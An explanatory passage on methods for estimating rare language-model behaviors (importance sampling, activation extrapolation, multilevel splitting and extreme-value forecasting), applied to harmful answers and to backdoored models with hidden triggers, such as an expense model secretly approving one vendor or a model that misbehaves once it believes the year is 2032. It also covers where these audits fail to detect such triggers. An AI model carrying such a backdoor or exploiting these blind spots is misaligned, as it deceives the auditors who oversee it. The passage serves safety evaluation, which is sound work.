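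The hard part is finding a good new distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. It treats each input position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Their other method can find these combinations because it takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's logit.

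### Recombining ordinary activations

The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't require any input that produces the target. The better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tried is called quadratic logit decomposition:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them into logits.
2. Choose a direction that is important for the target token. Split each activation into the part along that direction (a) and everything else (b).
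3. Combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic activations.
4. Calculate the share of these for which the target would have the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion pairs. The researchers can count the successes without checking each one, because once they sort the values of a, they can immediately find the ones that work with a given b.

Suppose the target wins only when a and b both have unusual values, each of which occurs on 1 input in 1,000. About 66 inputs would have a suitable a and about 66 a suitable b, but probably none would have both. Pairing every a with every b produces about 4,300 successes in 4.3 billion combinations, or one in a million.

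This estimate is correct only if a and b are independent. The method rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the network prevents both unusual values from occurring on the same input, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in a million.

The method also improves on random sampling only if both a and b affect whether the model outputs the target. If a alone determines this, pairing it with different values of b adds nothing. If they contribute equally, the method needs only about 1/√p inputs to detect an output with probability p, or 1,000 instead of a million in this example.

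### Why importance sampling won, and why its authors wanted more

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by their ratio to the truth:

loss = r − ln(r) − 1, where r = (true probability) / (estimate)

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Ordinary squared error would be tiny in both cases, since all the probabilities are close to zero. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

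| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat extrapolation on average, and the random walk did best on the two larger models. Results varied between distributions, though, and extrapolation beat the random walk on the Spanish fragments in all three models. Giving quadratic logit decomposition many more inputs helped, but its performance leveled off below that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption seems to have been the main obstacle.

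Wu and Hilton still favor work on extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string of bits is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a good estimate, 1 in 2^256.

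Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since the method first has to find inputs that produce the bad output. Training against an estimate from extrapolation might reduce the probability of failures for which nobody has an example.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described how this could apply to a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but the model might spot an implausible detail, such as the name of the president. The tester could instead randomize such details, so that a few of the articles might be convincing, and estimate the probability of bad behavior over all of them. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only if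 all three are active. Analyzing the model's internals could reveal this even if nobody had an input that activates all three.

Quadratic logit decomposition can't do this kind of analysis because it uses only the last layer. Hilton also acknowledges that the distinction between white-box and black-box methods is blurry here, since the importance sampling methods use gradients, which come from the model's internals. Hilton suggests judging explanations of a network by how well they help estimate quantities like these. This would be a prediction test whose score depends on rare behavior, which has little effect on an average.

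The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, which have less structure to find. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the center's newer algorithms can beat sampling on these networks, including for rare events. Beating sampling is much harder on trained networks.

### A different scoring rule changes the ranking

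Parulekar and Liu also reexamined the original comparison. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero because it had found no successful inputs, and the original loss is infinite for such an estimate. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A tester estimating the probability of an unseen behavior wouldn't normally have true probabilities to fit such a formula to.

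The new loss stays finite at zero, so the researchers could score the raw estimates:

loss = integral from the true probability to the estimate of (t − true probability) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε prevents the loss from becoming infinite. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates. When α is 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high, and a higher α penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the original loss. The researchers then weight the results so that the same relative error counts about equally at every target probability.

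They also introduced a new extrapolation method based on an older technique, multilevel splitting, which breaks one unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. The method fits a distribution to the model's ordinary last-layer activations and starts with 2,000 of these activations. In each round, it discards the 60% furthest from producing the target, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that round's cutoff. Because 40% survive, each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so reaching one in a million takes about 15 rounds (0.4^15).

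With underestimates and overestimates penalized about equally, the ranking looked very different:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Part of the change comes from Parulekar and Liu fixing a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition. The zeros also matter, because an estimate of zero for something that happens is the worst mistake in a safety test, and the earlier adjustment hid such mistakes.

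When the researchers raised α to 2, quadratic logit decomposition performed best on all three models because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error in an audit for catastrophic behavior. The new method also takes 300 to 400 times as long. Its lead on the two-layer model is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers excluded targets with unreliable true probabilities. A target with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 2^32 samples, so its "true" probability has a standard error of about 48%.

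The estimate also depends on an assumption about activations more extreme than any in the data. Parulekar and Liu assumed that extreme values are more common than a bell curve would imply. When they assumed a bell curve instead for 12 hexadecimal targets, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one under their usual assumption. The method may also reach activations that no actual input produces. All this evidence comes from single tokens in models with at most four layers.

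### Rare answers to a known question

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can give a harmful answer to a request they usually refuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

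Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the questions. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Because the weights correct for the intervention, it can help forecast the unaltered model's behavior.

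These probabilities are sensitive to wording. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A low estimate for one question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer similar questions safely.

More recent methods try to make the sampling more efficient. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that it is hard to train a model to recognize which unfinished answers will become harmful, because ordinary sampling yields few examples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no such training. It samples from the original model but periodically shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to lead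 to the rare event.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer also needs to know how bad the worst queries will be among millions that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the worst queries in a small test set. They call the chance that a query produces the behavior its *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it into a score:

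s = −ln(−ln p)

Their forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

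Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the forecast score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. As a simplified example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below, and we draw the line through just those two points:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
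| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

No test query had much chance of producing the behavior, but in a deployment with 100,000 queries, the query most likely to produce it would be expected to do so about once in 2,400 tries.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of all the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

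The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of it. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% among the later queries, the forecast predicted the increase in 75% of cases.

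Angell and colleagues combined their better estimates with a similar forecast and found the combination reliable on unseen queries. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so the test set contained other rewordings of the same request for nearly every unseen query.

### When the test set lacks the worst kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may start using it in new ways.

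*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can be poor even when both sets are drawn from the same source. If the most dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, a line fitted to the test scores describes only the other prompts, and the forecast could be far too low.

The researchers also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the researchers had split the prompts randomly between the test and deployment sets.

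Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, the training sets were large enough to contain the rare kinds of attack that succeed. A developer who doesn't know about a trigger can't ensure it appears in the training set.

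### What each method could say about a sharp trigger

Suppose the backdoor that makes the expense model approve anything from Halden Marine has no effect on other claims, even internally. If the test claims don't mention Halden Marine, the model will have the same activations and elicitation probabilities on them as a clean model. The forecast from the worst queries uses only these data, and quadratic logit decomposition and multilevel splitting on activations use only these data and the model's output layer. All three would therefore give both models the same estimate.

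Importance sampling on inputs has a better chance because it tries new inputs. If it succeeds, it also provides a working trigger, which is more useful to a tester than a probability. But the search relies on small changes that make the bad output more likely. If nothing short of the full name has any effect, the search would find the name only by luck. In Microsoft's poisoned models, however, fragments of the triggers often worked, and a search could build on those partial successes. Importance sampling on answers wouldn't help, because it leaves the claim unchanged. It could estimate how often the model approves a particular hotel bill by chance, but not what happens when the vendor changes.

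Extrapolation is more promising when a trigger combines conditions that occur separately in ordinary use. Mythos 5's break-in may be an example, since it combined an impossible task with mixed signs of whether the situation was real. If each condition affected the activations in its own way, a method could in principle predict their combined effect. Current methods are far from this because they estimate the probability of a single token, while a break-in takes many steps.

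Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. Because this distribution is artificial, the estimate wouldn't show how often the behavior would occur in real use.

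Hilton adds that an estimation method may need "advice" that points out a backdoor, because there may be no efficient way to find one. An interpretation that identified the vendor would be such advice. The company could then count the claims it receives from Halden Marine, test how often the model wrongly approves them, and calculate the rate without extrapolating.
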